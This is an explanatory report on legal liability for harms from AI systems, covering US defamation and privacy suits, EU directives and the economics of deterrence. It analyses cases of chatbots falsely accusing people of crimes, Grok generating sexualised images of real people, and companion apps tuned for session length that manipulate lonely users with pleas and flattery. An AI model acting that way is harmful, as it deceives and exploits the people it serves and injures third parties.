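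The fault requirement depends on who is suing. A private person like Paul generally has to prove negligence. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence must be clear and convincing and, against a company, must concern the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication. No employee writes a chatbot's replies or checks them before users see them, so a public figure will struggle to prove actual malice without having warned the company first.

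### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely described it as a complaint against Walters for fraud and embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

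1. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. The ABA Journal reports that he had seen warnings about errors and that ChatGPT had first told him it could not open the link. He established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and never published it.
2. Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice. The court accepted that OpenAI took reasonable care to reduce hallucinations, and AEI quotes its finding that nobody at the company had "any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false.
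3. He could not show any damages.

Paul could distinguish the first and third grounds if his colleagues believed the story and now avoid him. The second is a bigger problem, because any large developer can show that it works to reduce hallucinations. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, welcomes the court's refusal to make a developer liable for every hallucination but worries that arguments about industry standards will make such cases expensive. Paul would have to make those arguments, and he could ask why the company had no check like the one Kalai and colleagues tested, at least for questions about whether a named person had committed a crime. The company would reply that such a check uses more computing power and withholds some true answers, which is a weak excuse for an accusation of theft.

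### The suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In October 2025 he sued Google for 15 million dollars, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made about him between August and October that year, including accusations of rape and a shooting.

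In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit. She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, with evidence of which warnings the journalist saw. Starbuck also alleges that he sent Google's legal department two written notices before any of the 22 statements appeared. She reasoned that if the right people at Google read the notices and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. She also found that his fear of attack was a sufficient injury at this stage, even under Tennessee law.

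Her ruling gives plaintiffs less support than it appears to. On a motion like Google's, Delaware's courts ask only whether a claim is possible, and Google had assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Adams even let Starbuck rely on AI output stating that the system had spread falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this "sensational" theory of actual malice. A model that generates false criminal records can also generate a false account of its own design, so the theory will probably need support from Google's files.

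James Keene, an author whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, may have a stronger case. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his suit proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) reports that he also alleges the false statements continued until late that month, long after he complained. People use search engines to find out who someone is, so Google would find it harder than OpenAI did to argue that no reasonable reader would believe the answer.

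No court has yet awarded damages in any of these American suits. In Germany, a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews that had falsely linked two publishers to scams, but Google disputes the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

If a company becomes liable only after a warning, its cheapest response is to block answers about anyone who complains. That would help Paul once he discovered the story, but not people who don't know what the app tells others about them. The company could also keep rewarding the app for guesses and long sessions.

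### Private facts and fake nudes

Defamation law doesn't cover true statements. Most states recognise some or all of four privacy torts:

- Intrusion: prying into someone's private affairs in a highly offensive way.
- Public disclosure of private facts: publicising true information that is highly offensive to reveal and of no legitimate public concern.
- False light: publicising a false impression of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.
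- Appropriation: using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit.

Suppose Nora tells her AI companion about an abortion, and the company trains its model on her conversations. The model then repeats the story to one of her neighbours. The disclosure tort generally requires publicity, meaning communication to the public or to enough people that the matter is sure to become public, so one neighbour is too few. An intrusion claim would also be difficult because Nora volunteered the information, though she could argue that she never agreed to this use of it.

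The privacy torts also fit AI-generated nudes badly. A fake nude reveals no private fact, because the body it shows isn't the victim's. If everyone can see that a machine made the picture, it may not create the false impression that the false light tort requires either. Some states don't recognize that tort at all. Minnesota's highest court rejected it in *Lake v. Wal-Mart* (1998) but accepted the other three privacy torts. That case concerned a real photograph of two naked women, which had allegedly been circulated without their permission.

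Congress responded to such images with the Take It Down Act of 2025. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* explains that the Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires covered platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report. The Act gives victims no right to sue for damages, and it does much more to limit the spread of an image than to stop a tool from making one.

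### The litigation over Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered they could ask Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes a suit filed in November by Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of a website for Muslim women. She alleges that several accounts made such requests under a photo of her and that Grok replied by posting the images. Some showed her in lingerie or without her hijab, and others had insults written on her forehead. When she complained, X allegedly hid the images from her but left them visible to everyone else. She argues that removing the hijab attacked her religious identity, an injury that doesn't depend on whether anyone thought the pictures were real.

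Virginia and Oregon also sued that month. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states allege the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and that Oregon also alleges that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

xAI, the company that developed Grok, has blamed a user. In July it sued a South Carolina man for breaking its terms by making sexualised deepfakes, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over alleged sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (2026). Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out that xAI was then facing a suit over the same problem, and that its owner, Elon Musk, had promoted the trend.

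The harm from Grok's abusive images comes mainly from users' misuse, not from a proxy goal. A model that matched its users' wishes perfectly would still have produced the images and harmed other people. Refusing the requests would prevent this, but changing how the developer measures user satisfaction would not. xAI may still be liable for failing to make Grok refuse, since it could easily have foreseen such requests. A plaintiff could link the harm to engagement optimisation by proving that the company left out safeguards to increase use. A proposed class action, covered in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges a closer link to training. It claims that xAI feeds abusive outputs back into training, which makes Grok produce more of them.

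Minnesota has taken the more direct approach of banning tools that let users make sexualised images of people without their consent. Apps and websites that offer them have faced fines of 500,000 dollars since 1 August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). In September, a federal judge refused to block the law, although the US Justice Department had supported Musk's company, xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

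### Is manipulation a wrong in itself?

Victor's companion told no lies about him and revealed no secrets. If it wronged him beyond costing him 4,000 dollars, the wrong was in how it got him to pay. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) notes that writers disagree about what manipulation is, though the definitions it compares all involve influencing a choice by deception or trickery. Many philosophers define it more broadly, as steering someone by bypassing their judgement or exploiting its weaknesses.

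A case in which manipulation helps someone is the best test of whether it is wrong in itself. Suppose the companion's pleas of loneliness had made Victor stop smoking. He would be healthier, but if he learned that the system had tried 40 messages and kept the one that worked best on lonely men, he could reasonably object that it had exploited his loneliness instead of giving him a reason to quit. On a view that goes back to Immanuel Kant, manipulation fails to respect people even when the result is good, because it doesn't treat them as capable of weighing reasons and choosing their own ends.

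The law already protects people's right to decide what happens to their bodies. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a surgeon had permission to operate on a woman's right ear, decided during the procedure that her left ear was worse, and operated on that one. Minnesota's highest court treated this as battery even though he had operated skilfully, because the choice was hers whatever the medical result.

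The main objection is that nobody can cleanly separate manipulation from persuasion. Charities show donors pictures of hungry children, and a friend may cry when she asks someone to stay. Both appeal to feelings, but feelings often help people notice good reasons. Secrecy does not mark the boundary either, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when everyone can see it, and a good teacher may hide how hard she is working to hold a class's attention.

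There can be clear cases on either side of an unclear boundary, and a company's records may help to identify them. A friend who says she is lonely will usually stop saying so when she no longer is, whereas a system that selects messages only by revenue will send the plea whether or not it is true and whether or not Victor has any reason to act on it. Selection by revenue is too broad a test on its own, because it would also cover advertisers who choose headlines by sales. A court could also require evidence that the system overrode a choice the user had already made, for instance by sending more pleas after Victor had set himself a spending limit. The unclear boundary is a strong objection to a general ban on manipulation but a fairly weak one to a rule like that.

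No general American tort covers manipulation as such. Fraud requires a false statement that the victim justifiably relied on, and the company would argue that Victor knew he was talking to software. Krook would reply that people form emotional bonds with chatbots even when they know they are talking to software. Battery requires physical contact, and negligence requires damage. Intentional infliction of emotional distress would not cover a user who felt fine while the system gently steered him.

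The nearest doctrine is undue influence, which lets someone cancel a contract made under excessive pressure. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California teacher said that school officials had come to his flat and pressed him to resign after he had gone about 40 hours without sleep. The court let his case proceed and listed signs of undue influence, including an unusual time or place, insistence on an immediate decision and the absence of independent advisers. A plea for money at midnight, from a companion that Victor talks to alone, shows several of these signs. If he won, he could cancel his purchases and get his money back. But the doctrine does not help a user who was manipulated without paying, since there is no contract to cancel.

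Courts could create a new tort, as they did for privacy after Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for one in an 1890 article. They would have to define it narrowly enough to satisfy the First Amendment, and a user who suffered no harm to their health or finances might recover only a token sum. European Union legislators have instead banned some manipulative AI systems.

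## What can a person claim in the European Union?

European legislators have done more than judges to decide which harms from software the law compensates. Some of their rules are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and others are directives, which each state has to write into its own law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it defines software as a product, whether users install it or reach it over the internet. It also covers free apps if a business supplies them. In the United States, judges still disagree about whether software is a product, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

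Personal injury under the directive includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the binding articles) adds that a doctor must have certified the damage, and that it must affect the person's general health and possibly require treatment. A user whom the app only made unhappier would therefore recover nothing. Nora's diagnosed depression would qualify, even without physical symptoms or a special relationship with the company. She could recover the cost of therapy and lost income, and compensation for her suffering if her country's law allows it.

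The other three users cannot rely on the directive. Under recital 24, "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination, should not by themselves trigger liability". ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It says a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

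Nora would have to prove that the app was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but several rules help her. A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by adding a warning. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users, who here include lonely people. And a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the developers could not excuse the bedtime messages by saying that they had not programmed the system to send them.

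The company's best defence may be recital 13, under which information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's reply is information too. That argument would be fairly good against someone who followed one piece of false medical advice, but weak against Nora, who is complaining about how the software selects its messages. A court in Florida drew a similar distinction in *Garcia*.

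### Evidence and presumptions

Many European courts give claimants far less access to an opponent's files than American discovery does. Under the directive, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the judge to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile scattered records into a new document. If it fails to disclose the evidence it should, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the company only has to disclose evidence it has, which may not include any measure of its users' health.

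The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation when the damage is typical of that defect. The presumption of causation is less useful for a companion app than for an exploding bottle, because judges have no series of earlier cases linking depression to apps tuned for longer sessions.

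Nora would probably have to use a further presumption, which applies when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect. She then need only show that the defect or effect is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, and the company can still rebut the presumption.

How much the presumption helps depends on the country's ordinary standard of proof. German judges normally require something close to certainty, which a claimant relying on statistics can rarely offer. If "likely" means more probable than not, the presumption would let Nora meet roughly the same standard as an American plaintiff. Both would still lose if their only evidence were a small rise in the average user's risk.

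The app's terms cannot exclude or limit this liability. If a defective model from another developer contributed to the harm, Nora could collect the whole award from either company. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar rule for the United States. A court can reduce or refuse the award if her own fault contributed to the harm.

### Which products, and in which countries?

The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original date of 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the directive does not cover Nora's eight months of depression. But a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification happens through an update or continuous learning. A minor update would not count, but retraining the app for a different goal could if the change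 increased the risk and the company had not foreseen it in its first risk assessment.

Member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and several will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it in the federal law gazette on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

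The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another. In a country without a new law, Nora would have two slower and less certain options. She could ask a judge to interpret the existing law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording permits, or she could sue the state for her loss.

National laws will also differ. Reed Smith points out that compensation for suffering depends on national law, and that Finland and Sweden propose easier conditions for the presumption that helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case. The directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary those conditions, so courts may have to decide whether they can.

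### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a second directive, for people who sue over a developer's fault. It would have covered any damage that national law compensates, including the discrimination and privacy harms that the product directive leaves out. It would have changed the rules on evidence in two ways, without creating a new right to damages.

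One change was to let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, even before a suit began. The other was to have courts presume that a developer's breach of a legal duty had caused the AI system's output, if the duty was meant to prevent the damage and the breach probably influenced what the system did. The claimant would still have to prove that the output caused the damage.

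That last step is the hard one for Nora, because the presumption would have connected the company's fault to the bedtime messages, but she would still have had to prove that the messages caused her depression. She could not have used the disclosure rule either, because a companion app would not normally be high-risk. Amina would have gained more, because a system that evaluates borrowers is high-risk and she knows little about how it works.

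The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the decision as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Axel Voss, the centre-right member who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, immediately objected. In an October 2026 debate, the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens asked for a new liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full set of rules.

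The Commission takes a similar view. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly described the AI Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. The act may be sufficient for preventing harm, but it doesn't compensate people who have already lost money or been treated unfairly, because its fines go to public authorities.

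### Compensation for misuse of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many harms that product liability excludes. Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because a company broke the regulation.

The Court of Justice set out the basic conditions in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data. One man felt exposed and insulted at being linked to a party he rejected, and sued for 1,000 euros. The court held that a claimant must prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

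Later rulings held that fear that criminals will misuse stolen data can be damage, but a purely hypothetical risk is not. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), where a bank had sent a job applicant's salary details to the wrong person, the court accepted that worry or annoyance can be enough if the claimant proves it. The company is presumed to be at fault unless it shows that it was not responsible. The award must compensate and not punish, and in some cases an apology may be enough. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about 100 euros might be appropriate for someone who had only lost control of their data in a leak from Facebook.

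Paul can use Article 82 even though he never signed up for the app. The GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, and he can demand that the company correct or erase the story about theft. If the company broke its duty of accuracy, his humiliation counts as damage, and he doesn't have to prove negligence, unlike in an American defamation suit. The company would probably reply that no reasonable step could have prevented every false answer, much as OpenAI did in *Walters*. Paul's claim is much stronger if he complained and the app kept repeating the story.

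He is also better off in the EU if the app only repeated a colleague's gossip, a situation where Section 230 might apply in the United States. *Russmedia* (2025) concerned a Romanian website where a stranger had placed an advert falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The Court of Justice held that the site could not use the EU's exemption for hosting other people's content to escape its duties under the GDPR.

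Nora and Victor would need to identify unlawful use of their own data. If the app inferred from Nora's conversations that she was depressed, it was handling health data, which generally requires explicit consent. If it used Victor's loneliness to time its pleas without a valid legal basis, the 4,000 dollars he spent could count as material damage. Both must still show that the unlawful processing caused the loss, and Nora would find it hard to separate the effect of the inference from that of the conversations. But she could claim for proven distress even if she couldn't prove that the app had made her ill.

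### Pressure to buy and pressure to stay

Victor has a more direct claim under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids misleading and aggressive practices. Aggressive practices include using a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed choice. Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers harmed by either kind of practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract.

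Victor would argue that the companion used his reliance on it to sell him gifts. The company would reply that he is an adult who knew the price. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that even an average consumer's decisions may suffer from cognitive biases. That helps him, but he would still need evidence that the pleas changed what he bought. He is better off than in the United States in two respects. The economic loss rule does not apply, and EU law treats a clause that forces a consumer into private arbitration as potentially unfair. But in most European courts the loser pays part of the winner's legal costs, which is a deterrent for someone seeking 4,000 dollars. If the company is based in another member state, he could use a simplified written procedure for claims up to 5,000 euros.

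The Digital Services Act (DSA) would be more useful to someone harmed by a feed. Article 54 gives users a right to seek compensation for loss caused by a platform's breach of the act. The largest platforms must assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being, and must offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the act.

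A user would struggle to win damages on the basis of such a finding. The duty to reduce risks lets the platform choose its methods, so she would have to show that a lawful choice would have prevented her illness. A specific duty is easier to enforce. In October 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won an Amsterdam court order requiring Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to stop resetting that choice. The group did not have to prove that the profiled feed had made anyone ill. Nora probably can't use the DSA, because it regulates services that carry other people's content and her AI companion generates its own messages.

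### Why the ban on manipulation pays no damages

The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system that has this effect is prohibited even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

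Victims can complain to a regulator, but the act contains no right to compensation. It is a safety law for public authorities to enforce, and the Commission intended the two liability directives to deal with damages. The Commission has since withdrawn one of them, so a victim has to use the ban to support some other claim. Two readings of the ban could help Nora, though neither is certain. If she sued under the product directive, a judge who regarded the ban as a mandatory safety requirement would presume that the app was defective. A German judge might treat the ban as a statute that protects individuals, which would allow a negligence claim.

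The ban may also miss gradual harm from companion apps. Krook notes that the act covers significant harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from reinforcing a user's low mood through months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Krook is also sceptical of the act's requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine, citing evidence that such labels can increase their trust in it.

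### Amina's claim

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct and indirect racial discrimination in work, education, health care, and the supply of goods and services. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact, and a company can justify it only by showing that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Individuals can sue over indirect discrimination under EU law, whereas in the United States *Sandoval* bars private disparate-impact suits under Title VI.

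*CHEZ* (2015) closely resembles Amina's case. A Bulgarian electricity company fixed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, but at about head height elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read hers. The Court of Justice held that she could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours, and that even a genuine concern about tampering would not justify the practice if it was excessive. A lender's wish for longer sessions is a much weaker justification for charging people in one district 29 percent.

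Once Amina presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to disprove it. She can obtain some of those facts through the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. Such an explanation would not show Amina what other people paid, so she might need an equality organisation to compare offers across districts. From 20 November 2026, new EU rules on consumer credit also require lenders to tell customers when automated processing has personalised an offer.

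Amina is therefore in a much better position than she would be in the United States, where the CFPB has abolished the effects test for credit. Her advantage depends on the ground of discrimination, because EU law has no general ban on age or disability discrimination outside employment. An older borrower in her situation would rely on national law.

### National tort law

Where no EU rule provides compensation, claimants must use their own country's law of fault, and results vary widely between countries. German tort law protects a list of interests that includes health and personality. Nora could claim for a diagnosed illness. Paul could get an order against the false story without proving fault, but he could get money for injured dignity only if the violation was serious. The list does not cover Victor's lost money, so he would have to show that the company either harmed him deliberately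 in a way that offends basic standards of decency or broke a statute meant to protect him.

In France, by contrast, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, even if the damage is distress or purely economic loss. However, people who have a contract with the wrongdoer generally have to sue under contract law, which normally limits them to losses the wrongdoer could have foreseen. The general rule would help Paul, who has no contract. None of these national claims makes it easier to prove that months of conversation caused an illness.

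### Suing together

Under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, approved consumer organisations and public bodies can sue on behalf of many people. They can seek compensation or an order to stop an unlawful practice. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR, the DSA, the AI Act and the rules on unfair practices and defective products. Each country decides whether affected residents are included automatically or have to sign up. The Netherlands generally includes its own residents unless they opt out, while Germany requires people to register.

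An action for compensation has the same problem as an American class action, because the court has to work out whom the app harmed and by how much. An organisation seeking an order need not prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless. It could therefore ask a judge, without psychiatric evidence, to stop the app from sending new appeals after a user says goodnight, but it would have to show that the appeals break one of the listed laws. These cases are hard to fund because the organisations are usually non-profits, European courts rarely award punitive damages, and an organisation that loses may have to pay the company's legal bill.

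### The proposals on addictive design

Two bills would give such organisations a clearer rule to enforce. The Commission proposed the KIDS Act, on children's safety online, in September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change both.

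The Digital Fairness Act would turn the existing directive on unfair practices into a regulation and add nearly twenty new duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a blacklist of dark patterns, a ban on selling loot boxes (packages of random virtual prizes) to minors, and an off switch for addictive features. Companies would also have to show clearer prices for purchases in virtual currencies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), but this would be of little use to Victor, who knew what the gifts cost. The same article reports that companies could face fines of up to 6 percent of global turnover for cross-border abuses.

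The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer harm a year, or about 30 euros per EU resident. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) notes that the figure includes the value of lost time, for which courts seldom award compensation. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users.

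That objection is persuasive for an off switch. The people who most need the switch already find it hard to stop, and a company can choose where to put it and how to describe it. The switch also suits a feed better than a companion app. Nora could turn off autoplay or notifications, but if the developers trained the model to prolong conversations, that aim affects every reply and she has no separate feature to disable. A duty to offer her a version trained without a reward for session length would deal with the goal itself.

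## In theory, can the threat of damages change what developers optimise?

Most of the claims open to Nora and the others would bring them money but would not require the company to change the app. Economists argue that the threat of damages can still improve the app, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it.

### The deterrence model

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when the total cost

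x + p(x)h

is as small as possible. Under strict liability the company pays h after every accident, so this total is also its own expected cost. It therefore takes care up to the point where another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of harm, which is also the best level for society.

The cost of care for a developer pursuing a proxy goal is mostly lost revenue. Suppose that tuning a companion app for session length earns its developer $40 million a year more than a safer goal would, and harms 100,000 users by $1,000 each. The developer could switch to the safer goal or make smaller changes. The table's last three columns show its total cost (lost revenue plus damages) under three assumptions about what victims recover. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

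| What the developer does | Lost revenue | Harm to users | Cost if every victim recovers | Cost if 2% recover | Cost if 2% recover ten times their loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps session length as the goal | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| Stops appeals to stay after a user says goodnight | 6 | 45 | 51 | 6.9 | 15 |
| Stops those appeals and penalises flattery in training | 16 | 15 | 31 | 16.3 | 19 |
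| Drops session length altogether | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If every victim recovers damages, the developer stops the appeals and penalises flattery. It keeps session length as a target, because dropping it would cost another $24 million and prevent only $15 million of harm.

A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts define reasonable care as those two changes. The developer spends $16 million on them and owes nothing. But a court would need to know roughly what each change costs and how much harm it prevents, whereas under strict liability it needs to know only the harm. Negligence also leaves the remaining $15 million of harm with users, so the developer has no reason to consider that harm when deciding how many people to sign up.

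Market pressure is a poor substitute for liability here. Shavell notes that customers who fully understood a product's risks would pay less for a risky one, so in principle they could discipline a company without lawsuits. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment trusted the flattering model more.

### When few victims recover

Most people who lose $1,000 to an app will never sue, and many who do will lose. If 2 percent of the victims recover, the developer's expected liability is

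0.02 × 100,000 × $1,000 = $2 million.

The developer would have to give up $40 million a year to avoid that bill, so it keeps session length as its goal. Stopping the appeals after goodnight would cost it $6 million in revenue and save only $1.1 million in damages, so it wouldn't do that either. Delay weakens the threat further, because at an interest rate of 10 percent, a dollar due in seven years costs only about 51 cents today.

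The textbook solution is to raise the damages. If a wrongdoer pays for only a fraction p of the harm it does, each successful claimant should receive 1/p times her loss. With p at 2 percent, the multiplier is 50, so each claimant would receive $50,000 and the developer would again expect to pay for the whole $100 million of harm. A multiplier just above 20 would be enough if the developer could only keep optimising for session length or stop.

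Punitive damages are the closest equivalent in American law, but they cannot go that high. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and lawyers often treat nine to one as the practical ceiling. At that ratio, each claimant receives ten times her loss and the developer expects to pay $20 million, half of what it earns from the harmful goal. It would still optimise for session length, but it would now stop the appeals after goodnight, as the last column of the table shows.

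Actual awards seldom reach the ceiling. A plaintiff usually has to prove malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm* the Supreme Court suggested that a ratio of one to one may be the limit when the compensation is already large. In the K.G.M. trial, the jury found malice but awarded no more in punitive damages than in compensation. The Supreme Court has also rejected part of the economic reasoning behind the multiplier, which is meant to account for harm to people outside the case. Under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a jury may not punish a company directly for that harm.

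*State Farm* left room for higher ratios when a serious wrong causes a small economic loss or is hard to detect. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), bedbugs bit two guests at a Chicago motel whose managers knew about the infestation and had turned down an offer to spray every room for $500. A federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each guest on top of $5,000 in compensation, a ratio of about 37 to one. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that a wrongdoer caught half the time should pay twice as much when caught. Victor could use *Mathias* if he proved that managers knew what the pleas of loneliness did to users like him. It would help Nora less, because compensation for eight months of depression could be large enough to justify a much lower ratio.

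A legal system can also raise p. A successful class action or state suit covers every victim at once. But a state's penalty may have little to do with the harm. New Mexico's maximum of $5,000 per violation, applied once to each of the 100,000 users, would come to $500 million. If the developer were certain to pay $5,000 for every user it harmed, it would stop optimising for session length altogether, although the two smaller changes would have been better for society.

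### Shavell's test for choosing liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

**Knowledge.** Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets companies choose their own precautions. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that a regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. A one-hour limit on chatbot sessions, for instance, would apply to a language tutor as well as a companion app. Developers know more than officials about their training goals and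 their users' habits, but perhaps not about their users' health. Liability also depends on victims noticing the harm, which Amina may never do.

The threat of damages deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If an AI system harmed 100,000 users by $1,000 each, a large developer could pay the $100 million. A start-up with $3 million would lose the same amount whether it harmed 3,000 users or 100,000, so the threat gives it no reason to prevent the harm beyond the first 3,000. This is a reason to favour liability for the largest companies and regulation for small ones.

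The strongest point against liability is that developers may not be sued for the harm they cause. Shavell's examples are harms that are hard to trace to their source and harms spread thinly over many people. Depression among a feed's users is hard to trace, and small overpayments by an app's customers are spread thinly.

A regulator costs money every year, while courts cost money only after someone has been harmed. But Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. A $1,000 claim that needs a psychiatrist and an expert on algorithms would cost many times what the victim could win, so nobody brings it. The company then has no reason to make even a cheap change that would have prevented the harm.

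Overall, the test favours regulation for harm that is small for each person or hard to trace, and gives liability a larger role when a big company causes a diagnosed illness. Legislators can use both, which is generally best in the 1983 model because a standard sets a minimum and liability leads the most dangerous companies to exceed it. But if the chance of a suit is low enough, liability adds nothing to the standard. This may well be true for the developer in the table, where the chance is 2 percent.

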